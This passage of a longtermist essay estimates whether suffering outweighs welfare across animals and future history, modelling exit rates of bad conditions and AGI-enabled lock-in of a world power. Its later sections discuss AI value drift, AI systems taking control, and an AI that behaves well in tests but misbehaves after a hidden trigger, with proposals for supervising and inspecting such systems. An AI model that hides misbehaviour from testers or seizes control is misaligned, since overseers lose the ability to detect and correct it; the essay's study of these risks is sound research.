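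Farmed animals are still a tiny minority of all animals. In 2021, Callaghan and colleagues estimated that there are about 50 billion wild birds. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that there are about $10^{15}$ fish, $10^{18}$ land arthropods (insects, spiders, mites and their relatives) and $10^{21}$ nematode worms. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues raised the figure for arthropods in soil to about $10^{19}$. These rough estimates are for animals alive at one moment, so the number that live and die over a year or a million years is far larger.

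### Does suffering predominate in nature?

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that suffering exceeds enjoyment among wild animals. One of his arguments was about early death, and the other was about how evolution allocates feelings.

The argument from early death starts with how many offspring animals have. In a stable population, on average only two of a pair's offspring survive to replace them. Pairs in many species have thousands, and nearly all soon starve or get eaten. Ng presumed that an animal that dies before it can mate probably suffers more than it enjoys.

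Whether this is right depends on when feeling begins and how long dying takes. Suppose a fish has 2,000 young, one of which lives for three years while the rest starve after two days. If a bad day counts as −1 and a good day as +1, the young that die contribute −3,998 and the survivor about +1,095, so the total is negative. But if the young can't feel anything in their first two days, those that die contribute nothing and the total is positive.

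Ng's evolutionary argument treats enjoyment as a reward for behaviour that leads to reproduction, and suffering as a punishment for behaviour that doesn't. Both use some of the body's resources, since otherwise evolution would have made them limitless. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) restate and correct the model.

For every animal that reproduces, $n$ animals fail. Each successful animal gets enjoyment $E$ at a cost of $C_E$, and each failed animal gets suffering $S$ at a cost of $C_S$. Evolution makes the gap between success and failure, $E + S$, as wide as possible for a given total cost, $C_E + nC_S$. The best allocation satisfies

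$$S'(C_S) = nE'(C_E),$$

where the primes stand for the extra feeling that one more unit of cost buys. Because failure is more common than success, suffering has to be paid for more often, so evolution spends less on each case of it. Animals in species where 99 out of 100 die young should suffer less per death than those in species where half do.

So as $n$ rises, more animals suffer but each suffers less. Ng originally concluded that total suffering always exceeds enjoyment ($nS > E$), provided that suffering and enjoyment take the same resources to produce and that each extra unit of resources produces less feeling than the one before. He called this result the Buddhist Premise.

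It was a mistake to infer that suffering must exceed enjoyment if each extra unit of cost produces less additional feeling. Suppose nine animals fail for each one that succeeds, and a cost of $C$ produces $C^a$ units of feeling. If $a = 1/4$, the model gives about 4.3 times as much total suffering as enjoyment. If $a = 1/2$, the totals are equal. If $a = 3/4$, there is 81 times as much enjoyment as suffering, even though the returns still diminish. Suffering is certain to exceed enjoyment only if the square of the function also has diminishing returns, and nobody has a good reason to expect that it does or doesn't.

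Groff and Ng also try a logarithmic function, because people's perception of many stimuli is roughly logarithmic. The answer still depends on the size of evolution's budget. With nine failures per success and one choice of units, an average budget of 1 per animal gives a total enjoyment of 2.3 and a total suffering of 0.9. A budget of 3 gives a total enjoyment of 3.0 and a total suffering of 7.2. If a larger budget means more intense experience, animals with richer feelings may be more likely to have bad lives on balance, but Groff and Ng are unsure how to interpret the budget.

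In a talk that shares the paper's title, Groff points out that the correction refutes the mathematical argument but not the argument from early death. The correction also does not show that nature is good. *How much do wild animals suffer?*, a forum post about the result, says the paper does not show that enjoyment outweighs suffering.

The model also oversimplifies animals' lives by giving successful animals only enjoyment and unsuccessful ones only suffering. Michelle Graham, a researcher who responded to Groff's talk, noted that evolution can rarely optimise a single trait, because animals inherit constraints from their ancestors, and that biologists have almost no data to test the model. She also doubted that failing to reproduce affects the welfare of ants much, since most ants never reproduce. Groff and Ng allow that emotions may have evolved mainly to focus attention or regulate mood,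 in which case the balance of enjoyment and suffering would depend on entirely different factors.

In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), Heather Browning and Walter Veit challenge the main lines of evidence for predominant suffering and argue that many wild animals may have far better lives than the literature assumes. Dying may take up a small part of a life, and the rest can include eating, resting, exploring and play. Someone who watches a gazelle being killed sees a minute of terror but not the years of grazing before it. They don't claim to have settled the matter, and think both sides are relying on intuitions until scientists develop ways to measure welfare in the wild.

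Their case is strongest for long-lived animals such as elephants and albatrosses, which have few young and look after them. It's weaker for fish and insects, which are far more numerous and mostly die very young. For these species, the main question is whether the newly hatched can feel, and the evidence on that is limited.

### Weighting by capacity for welfare

A head count treats a shrimp and a person alike, which few people would accept. One alternative is to weight each animal by its welfare range, the distance between the best and worst it can feel, with the human range set at 1. For each kind of animal $k$, we multiply the number of lives $N_k$, their average length in years $L_k$, the welfare range $r_k$, and how well the lives go, $v_k$, on a scale from −1 to +1:

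$$W = \sum_k N_k L_k r_k v_k.$$

The philosopher Bob Fischer and his colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published estimates of animals' welfare ranges in 2023. Their median estimates are 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens, 0.089 for carp, 0.013 for black soldier flies and 0.002 for silkworms. The researchers assumed that only pleasure and pain matter to welfare, and they discounted each figure for the chance that the animal feels nothing.

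We can use them to compare a year of human life with a year of farming. Suppose humans average +0.2 and farmed animals −0.2, chickens live for six weeks and farmed fish for a year, and the carp figure holds for all farmed fish.

| Group | Years lived (billions) | Welfare range | How life goes | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.2 billion humans | 8.2 | 1 | +0.2 | +1.64 |
| 75 billion chickens | 8.7 | 0.332 | −0.2 | −0.57 |
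| 124 billion farmed fish | 124 | 0.089 | −0.2 | −2.21 |

Humans and chickens together come to about +1.1, but fish bring the sum down to about −1.1. Fischer's team is very unsure of the ranges. At the low end of its estimates (the 5th percentile), the range is 0.002 for chickens and zero for carp, and the sum rises to about +1.6. Humans and farmed animals also may not be equally far from neutral. If chickens and fish are at −0.5, the median ranges give a sum of about −5.3.

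Wild animals count for far more than all of this unless their weights are almost zero. If the silkworm's weight of 0.002 applied to $10^{19}$ soil arthropods, the arthropods would count as much as $2 \times 10^{16}$ humans, over two million times the present population. At equal levels of happiness or misery, humans would outweigh them only if the average arthropod's range were less than about one billionth of a human's.

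An average weight for insects can mislead, because it combines a guess about whether they feel anything with a guess about how much they feel. Insects add nothing to the total if they feel nothing, however many there are, but if they do feel, they probably determine whether the total is positive or negative. The sign of the total to date therefore depends mostly on which animals count and by how much, and then on whether the most numerous of those animals have had good lives. What we know about human happiness hardly affects the sign once small wild animals have any real weight.

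### How large a good future would have to be

To see what it would take to reverse a negative past, we need an estimate of the bad lives in each version of it. Farming has recently produced about 200 billion land animals and fish a year. At that rate, it would produce five trillion in 25 years, so we use five trillion bad lives as a round figure for farming so far. For wild animals, if $10^{15}$ fish have been alive at any time over the past 400 million years and each lived for a year, there have been $4 \times 10^{23}$ fish lives. In the pessimistic case, all of them were bad.

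The table shows how long it would take 125 million human births a year to offset each deficit by head count, if there were no further bad animal lives.

| Deficit from the past | If all new lives are good | If 80% are good |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50 billion more bad human lives than good | 400 years | 670 years |
| All 117 billion human lives bad | 940 years | 1,560 years |
| Five trillion bad farmed lives, human record even | 40,000 years | 67,000 years |
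| $4 \times 10^{23}$ bad fish lives | $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ years | $5.3 \times 10^{15}$ years |

The assumption that no more bad animal lives follow matters a lot. If farmed animals have bad lives, a farming industry of today's size adds about 200 billion bad lives a year, against at most 125 million good human lives. By head count, good lives can't start to catch up until farming shrinks by more than 99.9% or treats animals much better. Wild animals will also keep living and dying for as long as nature persists.

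Only a future in space could offset a bad past for fish. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, but the requirement in the last row of the table is millions of times longer. The requirement falls to about $3.6 \times 10^{22}$ human years if we use the carp's welfare range and assume that future people are as far above neutral as the fish were below it. That is still 36,000 times the number of human years in Bostrom's Earth-bound future, which has $10^{16}$ lives of a century each. His estimate of $10^{34}$ years for biological humans spread across the accessible universe would be far more than enough.

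If fish have instead mostly had good lives, the past holds a surplus so large that even $10^{16}$ miserable human lives on Earth couldn't make the total negative. The past is a tiny share of history if we count only humans, but once we count fish, that is true only for futures on the scale of stars and galaxies. One star running $10^{25}$ digital minds would host 25 times as many minds at once as all the fish in this example, enough to reverse the total in either direction within a single generation.

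## How long a bad condition must last to settle the total

Later lives can reverse the sign of an all-time total, so a bad condition settles the sign only if it outweighs whatever comes after. Sotala and Gloor's phrase about a world locked into bad conditions doesn't specify how long they last. A thousand years of misery would seem permanent to the people living through it, but would be only a millionth of a billion-year future.

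### Three definitions of lock-in

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) writes that humanity loses its potential when it gets locked into a bad set of futures. These could be a world without humans, a world where civilisation has collapsed for good, or a dystopia where civilisation survives in a terrible form. He uses "lock-in" in roughly its everyday sense, to mean that key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change.

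Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman decided against this wording in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research group Forethought. Whether something is possible to change depends on who might change it and what options they have, which is hard to specify if someone has created beings that dislike certain changes. For example, digital workers might be able to abolish their working conditions by a simple vote, but have been designed to hate the idea. Change would be possible in the sense that they could vote for it, but there would be no realistic chance that they would.

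Finnveden and colleagues instead say that an event locks in some feature of the world if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about its long-run outcome, and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. They judge the chances from the viewpoint of someone who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't predict the weather, so merely feeling sure about the future isn't enough. Human extinction counts as lock-in, and so does a wave of space colonists leaving in so many directions that nobody can ever coordinate them again. Lock-in can also be temporary, as when the same values hold for a billion years until our descendants meet aliens. They admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his first guess about the good society from a people who have thought for so long that they are unlikely to change their minds.

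William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that lock-in should not require change to be impossible. Rulers may be able to change society and simply never do it, and such cases include some of the most important examples. Defining lock-in as a state of society that will very probably persist also has problems, because a loose reading of "persist" includes too much and a strict one excludes a society stuck in endless cycles of boom and bust. MacAskill adds that if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligent AI, the winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future is.

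MacAskill considers Finnveden and colleagues' definition the best available but objects that it has no sharp boundary, since nobody can say how large a drop in uncertainty is enough. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An effect qualifies if it could easily not have happened, if we should expect it to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if it changes how good we should expect the distant future to be.

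Finnveden and colleagues' definition is the most useful for describing when a future narrows, but we can't use it to determine whether a total is negative. Suppose every civilisation like ours were bound to end up under the same cruel regime. The regime would not be a lock-in in their sense, because there would have been no uncertainty to reduce, nor path-dependent in MacAskill's, because history could not have gone otherwise. Yet it could easily make the total negative. To determine whether it does, we need the exit rate, the yearly probability that a lasting condition ends.

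### Four histories

Suppose that 50 million more good lives than bad ones begin in each good year, and that the reverse is true in each bad year.

A permanent bad condition may come too late to make the total negative, as with the miserable remnant of one million people described earlier. If humanity has a million good years, then 200,000 inescapable bad ones, and then dies out, the total is 50 trillion minus 10 trillion, or +40 trillion.

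The total can also be predictably negative without any lock-in. Suppose each century independently has a 60% chance of being bad. Bad spells then last 250 years on average, and the next century always has a 40% chance of being good. Over 10,000 centuries, though, about 6,000 will be bad and 4,000 good, for a total of around −10 trillion. The chance that good centuries outnumber bad ones is practically zero.

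Extinction can make a negative total final. If there have been 50 billion more bad lives than good ones and all sentient life dies out tomorrow, the total stays at −50 billion forever. This history fits the definition in Sotala and Gloor's table. It also fits their remark that things would never get better, although nobody suffers after the extinction. Human extinction alone might not make the total final. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived us, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. Its members' lives would also count towards the total.

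Sotala and Gloor are mainly concerned with a bad condition that outlasts everything else. If 100 million bad years follow a million good ones, the total is 50 trillion minus 5,000 trillion, or −4,950 trillion. The bad condition itself makes this total negative, and people suffer for as long as it lasts.

### The length required

Suppose a bad condition begins now and has a constant exit rate $h$. The chance that it is still going after $t$ years is $e^{-ht}$. Over a future of $T$ years, the average number of bad years is

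$$\int_0^T e^{-ht}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-hT}}{h},$$

so the expected share of the future that is bad is

$$f = \frac{1-e^{-hT}}{hT}.$$

Let each bad year add a deficit of $d$ to the total, and let each year after the bad condition ends add a surplus of $s$. Both can stand for numbers of lives or for welfare. If we ignore the past, the expected total is

$$T\,[\,s(1-f) - d f\,],$$

which is negative when

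$$\frac{1-e^{-hT}}{hT} > \frac{s}{s+d}.$$

Ignoring the past is reasonable for a long future if only humans count, but not if fish do.

When bad years are as bad as good years are good, the right-hand side is one half. Solving the equation numerically gives $hT \approx 1.59$, so the bad condition's mean duration, $1/h$, must exceed about $0.63T$. In a billion-year future, it must exceed about 630 million years, which requires a yearly exit chance below about 1.6 in a billion.

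| Deficit per bad year, relative to surplus per good year | Share of the future that must be bad | Mean duration required | Highest exit rate in a billion-year future |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One tenth | 91% | 5.2 $T$ | 0.19 in a billion |
| Equal | 50% | 0.63 $T$ | 1.6 in a billion |
| Ten times | 9% | 0.09 $T$ | 11 in a billion |
| A thousand times | 0.1% | 0.001 $T$ | 1 in a million |

The mean duration can exceed $T$ because it describes how long the condition would last if the future had no end.

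A million bad years may therefore not be enough to settle the expected total of a billion-year future. Each bad year would have to be about a thousand times as bad as a good year was good. A bad regime could reach that ratio by running far more minds than its successor or by making them suffer far more intensely, but the claim that it would do so needs a separate argument.

The expected total can be negative even when the total is more likely to be positive. With equal intensities and a mean duration of $0.63T$, the bad condition has only a 45% chance of filling more than half of the future. The mean duration has to exceed about $0.72T$ for a negative total to be more likely than not.

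Growth raises the bar further. A civilisation that spreads through space in all directions at a steady speed fills a volume that grows as the cube of time, and its population might grow in proportion. The number of people who have lived up to time $t$ then grows as $t^4$. The first half of such a future contains only a sixteenth of its lives. A bad period that fills the first fraction $x$ outweighs the rest when

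$$x^4 > \frac{s}{s+d},$$

where $d$ and $s$ are now amounts per person. With equal intensities, $x$ has to be above 84%. If bad lives are ten times as intense as good ones, 55% is enough. A million bad years at the start of a billion-year future would hold only a trillionth of its lives. This assumes that the population grows just as fast in the bad period as in the good one. If the bad regime forbids space travel and its successor doesn't, the bad period contains an even smaller share.

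A fixed end date is artificial, however, and dropping it can make the requirement much easier to meet. Suppose there is a yearly chance $e$ of extinction in good times and bad. A good age then lasts $1/e$ years on average. Each year the bad condition turns good with probability $h$ or ends in extinction with probability $e$, so the expected total is

$$-\frac{d}{h+e} + \frac{h}{h+e}\cdot\frac{s}{e}.$$

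This is negative when $h/e < d/s$. If the intensities are equal, it is negative whenever the bad condition is less likely to turn good in a given year than to end in extinction. With a yearly extinction risk of one in 100,000 and a yearly chance of reform of one in a million, the bad condition lasts about 91,000 years on average. That is long enough to make the result negative, because there is a 10 in 11 chance that no good age follows.

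Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, since it could give up growth and technological progress. They are less sure about longer periods, which would require space travel and might bring contact with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they put the overall probability at 20% or more. Millions of bad years would settle the total only if the whole future is fairly short or those years are extremely intense, while a trillion would settle it in almost any future. These figures estimate whether such a society is feasible, not whether anyone would build it.

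### Where a drifting world ends up

The calculation so far starts with a world already in a bad condition, but ours has not settled into a stable state. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, we should expect it to enter one eventually.

To see which one, let $b$ be the yearly chance of entering a permanent bad state, $g$ the chance of entering a permanent good one, and $e$ the chance of extinction. The world is still drifting after $t$ years with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda = b + g + e$ (the first $e$ is the mathematical constant). The probability that the bad state comes first is

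$$\int_0^\infty b\,e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{b}{b+g+e}.$$

In a made-up example, an unsettled world has a 0.02% chance each year of entering the bad state, a 0.06% chance of entering the good state and a 0.02% chance of going extinct. These add up to 0.1% a year, so the world stays unsettled for 1,000 years on average, and half of all such worlds settle within about 700 years. The world ends up in the bad state 20% of the time, in the good state 60% and extinct 20%. The average wait is the same for all three outcomes.

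Only the ratios between the three chances affect where the world ends up. If all three were a hundred times smaller, the wait would be 100,000 years, but the bad state would still come first in a fifth of cases. A tiny yearly chance of a permanent bad state therefore doesn't by itself make that outcome unlikely.

If the permanent states last for a billion years, the thousand years of drifting hardly affect the total, and its sign is settled long before most of the lives it counts begin. The good state is three times as likely as the bad one, so the expected total is positive if good and bad years are equally intense. It becomes negative if each bad year is more than three times as bad as a good year is good. Even when the expected total is positive, one history in five ends in pan-generational net suffering.

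### When the yearly chances change

Both derivations assume constant chances, which is their weakest point. A drifting world may never settle if its chances of settling fall fast enough. Suppose the combined yearly chance starts at 0.1% and shrinks by 0.2% of its value each year. The chances then add up to 0.5 over all of time, and the world has a 61% chance ($e^{-0.5}$) of drifting forever. If the ratios between the chances stay the same, the bad state comes about in 8% of histories instead of 20%.

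A short period of unusual danger has the opposite effect. If the yearly chance of the bad state is 0.4% for the first century and then returns to 0.02%, while the other two chances stay constant, the bad state comes first about 44% of the time, more than twice as often as it would without the dangerous century. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* allows for several such periods, which it calls "great filters", and for extinction risk that falls exponentially. It calculates the value of reducing extinction risk in 20 scenarios with different patterns of risk and growth. The results depend heavily on how long the reduction lasts, and the value is great only if it lasts for a time that may be implausibly long.

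The exit rate could fall too, because a regime can use each period in power to prepare for the next. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to keep power for ten years and use those years to make another 20 very likely, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The regime would need to survive 27 stages to last more than a billion years. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage, its chance of surviving all 27 is $0.9^{27}$, or about 6%. With a 99% chance at each stage, it is about 76%. A regime with a constant exit rate and a 90% chance of surviving each decade would last less than a century on average and would have essentially no chance of reaching even 10,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues note that when stability builds up in this way, there may be no sharp moment at which lock-in happens.

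Even if the true exit rate is constant, our uncertainty about it has a similar effect. Tarsney points out in a footnote to *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that if we don't know the rate at which events occur, a long stretch without one is evidence that the rate is low. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a bad condition's exit rate is one in a thousand a year and a 10% chance that it is one in a trillion. In one case out of ten, the condition fills nearly all of a billion-year future, so its expected share of that future is 10%. The expected total is then negative if bad years are more than nine times as intense as good ones. Averaging the two rates first would be a mistake, because it gives a rate of 0.09% a year and implies a share of about a millionth, which is too low by a factor of about 90,000.

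Estimates of how long a typical dictatorship lasts are of limited use here. The expected number of bad years depends mostly on the chance that some condition lasts exceptionally long, and past regimes provide little evidence about that chance because none had the means to last that long.

### Do effects wash out?

Many people doubt that anything we do now could matter in a million years. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we can't be justified in believing that any action we take now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is that we can't justifiably guess which actions are more or less likely to have good effects that far ahead, and he applies this to nuclear war and human extinction. Another argument is that any action might have infinitely many good and bad effects, which would swamp every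 finite one.

A simpler reason for doubt is that small chances of reversal compound over time. If an effect has a 1% chance of being undone each century, the probability that it lasts a billion years is $0.99^{10{,}000{,}000}$, which has more than 43,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

Tarsney modelled this worry. He asks whether longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future, still holds if later events tend to erase those effects. In his model, someone tries to put the world into a better state $S$, but "exogenous nullifying events" can later make that effort irrelevant. Some push the world out of $S$ whatever happened earlier, as when a catastrophe destroys a civilisation that someone had saved. Others bring $S$ about anyway, as when a new species builds a civilisation after ours has died out. If such events occur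 at a combined rate of $r$ a year, the chance that the original effort still makes a difference after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$.

For a civilisation that stays on Earth, the expected value of the effort is

$$p\,v\int_0^T e^{-rt}\,dt,$$

where $p$ is the increase in the probability of reaching $S$, and $v$ is how much better $S$ is per year. It's the same integral as the one for the expected number of bad years. For a civilisation that settles space, $v$ grows roughly as the cube of time. A tenfold drop in $r$ can then make the effort up to about 10,000 times as valuable.

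Tarsney applies the model to a choice between spending $1 million on preventing human extinction and spending it on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. He cautiously assumes that the first option raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only two in 100 trillion. Preventing extinction then does more good in expectation if $r$ is below about 0.0135% a year and humanity settles space, or below about 1.2 in 100 million a year and humanity stays on Earth. Once he allows for a small chance that $r$ is very low and the future very large, preventing extinction does far more good in expectation. But that result depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and he is uncomfortable relying on them.

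Tarsney also treats $r$ as constant, partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring longtermism. His model starts a thousand years from now, when any present period of danger may be over, and he notes that new technology might create risks nobody has imagined. He suspects that reforms of institutions or values are easier to undo than extinction, or easier for others to achieve later, so $r$ is probably higher for them. That would apply to most ways of preventing a bad regime, unless the regime would have been very hard to remove.

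MacAskill replies to the general objection by arguing that a history of constant change doesn't imply a future of constant change. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in one slot. He argues that two of the main causes of change so far, the deaths of rulers and the arrival of disruptive new technology, could both end. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. This estimate is a personal judgement, and the roulette analogy assumes that society has stable states to settle into. But the objection also assumes that the rate of change will never fall close to zero, and a modest chance that it will is enough to make long-lasting effects possible.

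Even if the objection is right, it concerns our influence on the total and not the total's sign. Suppose the world keeps switching between a bad condition that lasts 10,000 years on average and a good one that lasts 30,000. The two switching rates add up to $r$, about one in 7,500 a year, so after 100,000 years the starting condition hardly affects which condition the world is likely to be in, and any effort to choose it has lost nearly all its effect. In the long run, the world spends a quarter of its time in the bad condition wherever it starts. The total of a long future will almost certainly be positive if bad years are less than three times as intense as good ones, and almost certainly negative if they are more than three times as intense. In the second case, the only way to prevent a negative total is to change how long the two conditions last or how bad the bad one is.

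## Lock-in by a power that cannot be displaced

If bad years are as bad as good years are good, the expected total of a billion-year future is negative only if a bad condition has less than about a 1.6-in-a-billion chance of ending each year. No government has been close to that durable. The economist Bryan Caplan points out on Econlib (2005) that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than 13 years, and that the Soviet Union and China both became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or whether we were lucky. If it was luck, later rulers could study the failures and avoid them.

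People who worry about this call it "stable totalitarianism", which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* to mean a global totalitarian regime that lasts for an extremely long time. Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. A regime would have to last far longer than a thousand years to determine whether a billion-year future contains more bad lives than good.

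### Why past regimes ended

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four things that have brought governments down or changed their course: outsiders, the deaths of leaders, new technology and revolt.

Outsiders can invade. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also change a country by example. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier.

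New technology can favour new values. Farming brought people into larger groups, which suited hierarchies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Many revolts have succeeded only because soldiers or police joined them or stood aside.

Researchers disagree about how much the deaths of leaders matter. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Anders Sandberg estimated from data on past leaders that if nobody aged, the average dictator's time in power would increase by only about four years, from roughly 12. Most dictators lose power to ambitious people around them long before they die of old age. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012 and found that the regime was still intact through the following year in 87% of cases (*When dictators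 die, stability reigns*, 2016).

These findings contradict Caplan less than they seem to. The Soviet Union would count as a regime that survived Stalin's death, because the Communist Party stayed in power, yet it killed far fewer of its own people afterward. For the all-time total, such a change in what a regime does matters more than whether the regime survives.

In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, a 2025 conference paper, Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed around 55. Medical progress is one of three explanations he examines.

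Sandberg's small number shows why removing one cause of change achieves so little. If the four causes act independently, the exit rate is their sum:

$$h = h_{\text{outsiders}} + h_{\text{death}} + h_{\text{technology}} + h_{\text{revolt}}.$$

Suppose each of the four causes adds 0.5% a year to the chance that the regime ends. The regime then lasts 50 years on average. If its rulers abolish death, the average rises to 67 years, and if they completely remove three of the four causes, it rises to only 200. To get the annual chance anywhere near one in a billion, they would have to remove nearly all of every cause at once, including any that nobody has thought of. No past ruler could do that, so we can learn little from past rulers' failures about one who could.

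### The argument that AGI changes this

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all four causes. Their argument has three parts, and we need to add a fourth to get from what is possible to what might happen:

1. A power can store its goals, however complex, for as long as it likes without losing anything.
2. It can build AI systems that pursue those goals competently and go on doing so as they learn.
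3. If it already dominates the world, these systems can protect it from disasters and rivals.
4. Someone will gain that kind of dominance and use it to make their rule or their values last.

The paper presents the arguments about storage and defence as solid. It expresses less confidence that AI systems would stay loyal, and it discusses only briefly whether anyone would attempt lock-in.

### Storing a goal without errors

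Writing preserves a ruler's wishes only roughly. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about gene editing. A future power could instead keep an emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length, and consult it on each new question.

Computers occasionally make errors, and over millions of years even rare ones would add up. The standard remedy is redundancy. Suppose several machines independently perform each step of a calculation and the majority's answer goes on to the next step. If each machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each step, the majority of three machines is wrong about three times in a million, and the majority of five about once in 100 million. Each extra pair of machines makes an error about 300 times less likely.

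For this reason the cost grows slowly. The chance that most of $n$ machines fail together shrinks roughly as $e^{-cn}$, where $c$ depends on how reliable each machine is. A calculation with $w$ steps then goes wrong somewhere with probability of about $we^{-cn}$. To keep that probability down to some small number $\varepsilon$, we need

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(w/\varepsilon)}{c}$$

machines per step, so the total work grows in proportion to $w \log w$. In the example, five machines keep the chance of an error in a million steps at about 1%, and eleven machines keep it well below 1% for a trillion steps. The second calculation is a million times longer but needs only about twice as many machines.

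An earthquake could destroy every copy kept in one building, so in a comment on the paper, Finnveden imagines five backups in different places, each with a 0.1% chance of being lost on any given day and each replaced within a day. The probability that all five fail on the same day is $(0.001)^5 = 10^{-15}$. A billion years contain about $3.65 \times 10^{11}$ days, so the chance that at least one backup is always working is about 99.96%. With four backups it would be about 69%, and with three it would be practically zero. Correcting small errors within each backup takes another factor of five, so the power needs 25 times the storage of a single copy, which would be trivial for a world government.

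These calculations assume that failures are independent. Extra copies give no protection against a war that destroys every data centre, or against a fault in software that all the copies share. If such events have a yearly chance of one in a million, the stored goal lasts a million years on average, however many copies there are. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could still destroy the record. Whether the goal survives then depends on the AI systems themselves and on the power's enemies.

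### Keeping the machines loyal

Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AGI has the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think this problem would be easier for a dominant power than it is for today's developers. The power would need only human-level AI, and the AI's values would only have to be similar enough to the power's. It could also ban competing systems, which would let it take as long as it liked to develop its own.

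If the power fails, they think AIs with unintended goals are more likely to end up ruling the world than ordinary politics is to resume. Such a world might be just as hard to escape, and Sotala and Gloor set their story of suffering workers in it. So doubts about whether anyone can control AI bear on who would hold power, but they aren't clearly a reason to expect that lock-in won't happen.

Even an AI that starts out loyal has to learn about the world, and learning may change its values, a process known as value drift. Human values seem to be spread across the same habits and intuitions that we use for everything else, and an AGI's might be too. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, sees good reasons to doubt that an AI's values could sit in a separate module, unaffected by what the rest of the system learned. The concepts that define a goal can also shift.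 A system ordered to protect "the nation" may have no clear way to follow that order once most citizens are digital minds with copies in several countries.

Finnveden and colleagues propose a solution that works even if an AI's goals can't be separated from its learning. The power keeps the original system and starts a fresh copy for each difficult decision. This copy has had no time to drift and learns only what it needs for the case. Since even a short briefing might sway it, several copies hear the evidence in different orders, help decide what further copies are told, and compare their conclusions. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill likens this to having the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton on call to interpret the US Constitution.

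Most working systems could return to a tested state often. Systems that do research and engineering couldn't do this because they need long experience, but copies with less experience could supervise them and approve each new design.

Comparing copies removes only random drift. If each of 11 copies independently has a 5% chance of drifting, a majority will drift together only about six times in a million. But if the same new argument persuades all 11, the vote won't correct the change. A power that feared this could keep its systems away from the argument, or go further and stop all philosophy, or all technological and social change. A government that cared about getting things right would lose a lot by doing this, but a cruel and incurious one might not mind.

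An AI might also behave well in tests and badly later. For example, it might misbehave only after someone shows it the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. It can check the factors instantly by multiplying them, but the testers can't find them, so they can't create this situation in a test. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system closely whenever it meets something that no test could have included, and using tools to inspect its internal workings. They think it more likely than not that a patient power could develop AGI transparent enough for this, though they say the uncertainty is significant.

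Overall, they think it more likely than not that a power could eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every source of drift, and a source they missed could matter a great deal over such long time spans. A flaw with a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending the regime would probably never show up in a century of testing, but it would end the regime after a million years on average. That is about 600 times too soon to make a billion-year future bad on balance, if bad and good years are equally intense.

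### Do large institutions decay?

Hanson objects that a long life doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, and their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it "consistently rots" as programmers patch it and the systems around it change. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he adds that civilisations and empires have consistently risen and fallen, and asks whether global governance will be more like them or like an open field of competitors, which keeps innovating.

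There are two replies. Firms and nations change partly because new people keep replacing the old ones, and resetting systems to their original state would stop that. They also change because the world around them changes, and a global power could stop much of that by halting progress. It would then be poorly prepared for anything new, but it might face little that was new if it had already mastered the technology it needed.

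The other reply is that a regime can decay without collapsing. Decaying empires have usually fallen because a healthier neighbour invaded or their own soldiers gave up on them. A world government with no neighbours and a robot army could become steadily more wasteful and incompetent without falling. Such a regime may be worse for the all-time total than one that works well. Hanson's evidence therefore counts strongly against a regime's values lasting, but less strongly against its subjects remaining trapped.

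### Disasters and rivals

Natural disasters seem to be a minor threat. Toby Ord estimates that they pose an existential risk of about one in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would last about a million years on average. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a civilisation of AIs would survive much longer, because pandemics wouldn't affect it and it could run on nuclear power while dust from an asteroid impact or volcanic eruption blocked the sun. The sun will kill complex life in one to two billion years, so a power that lasted longer than that would have to spread to other stars.

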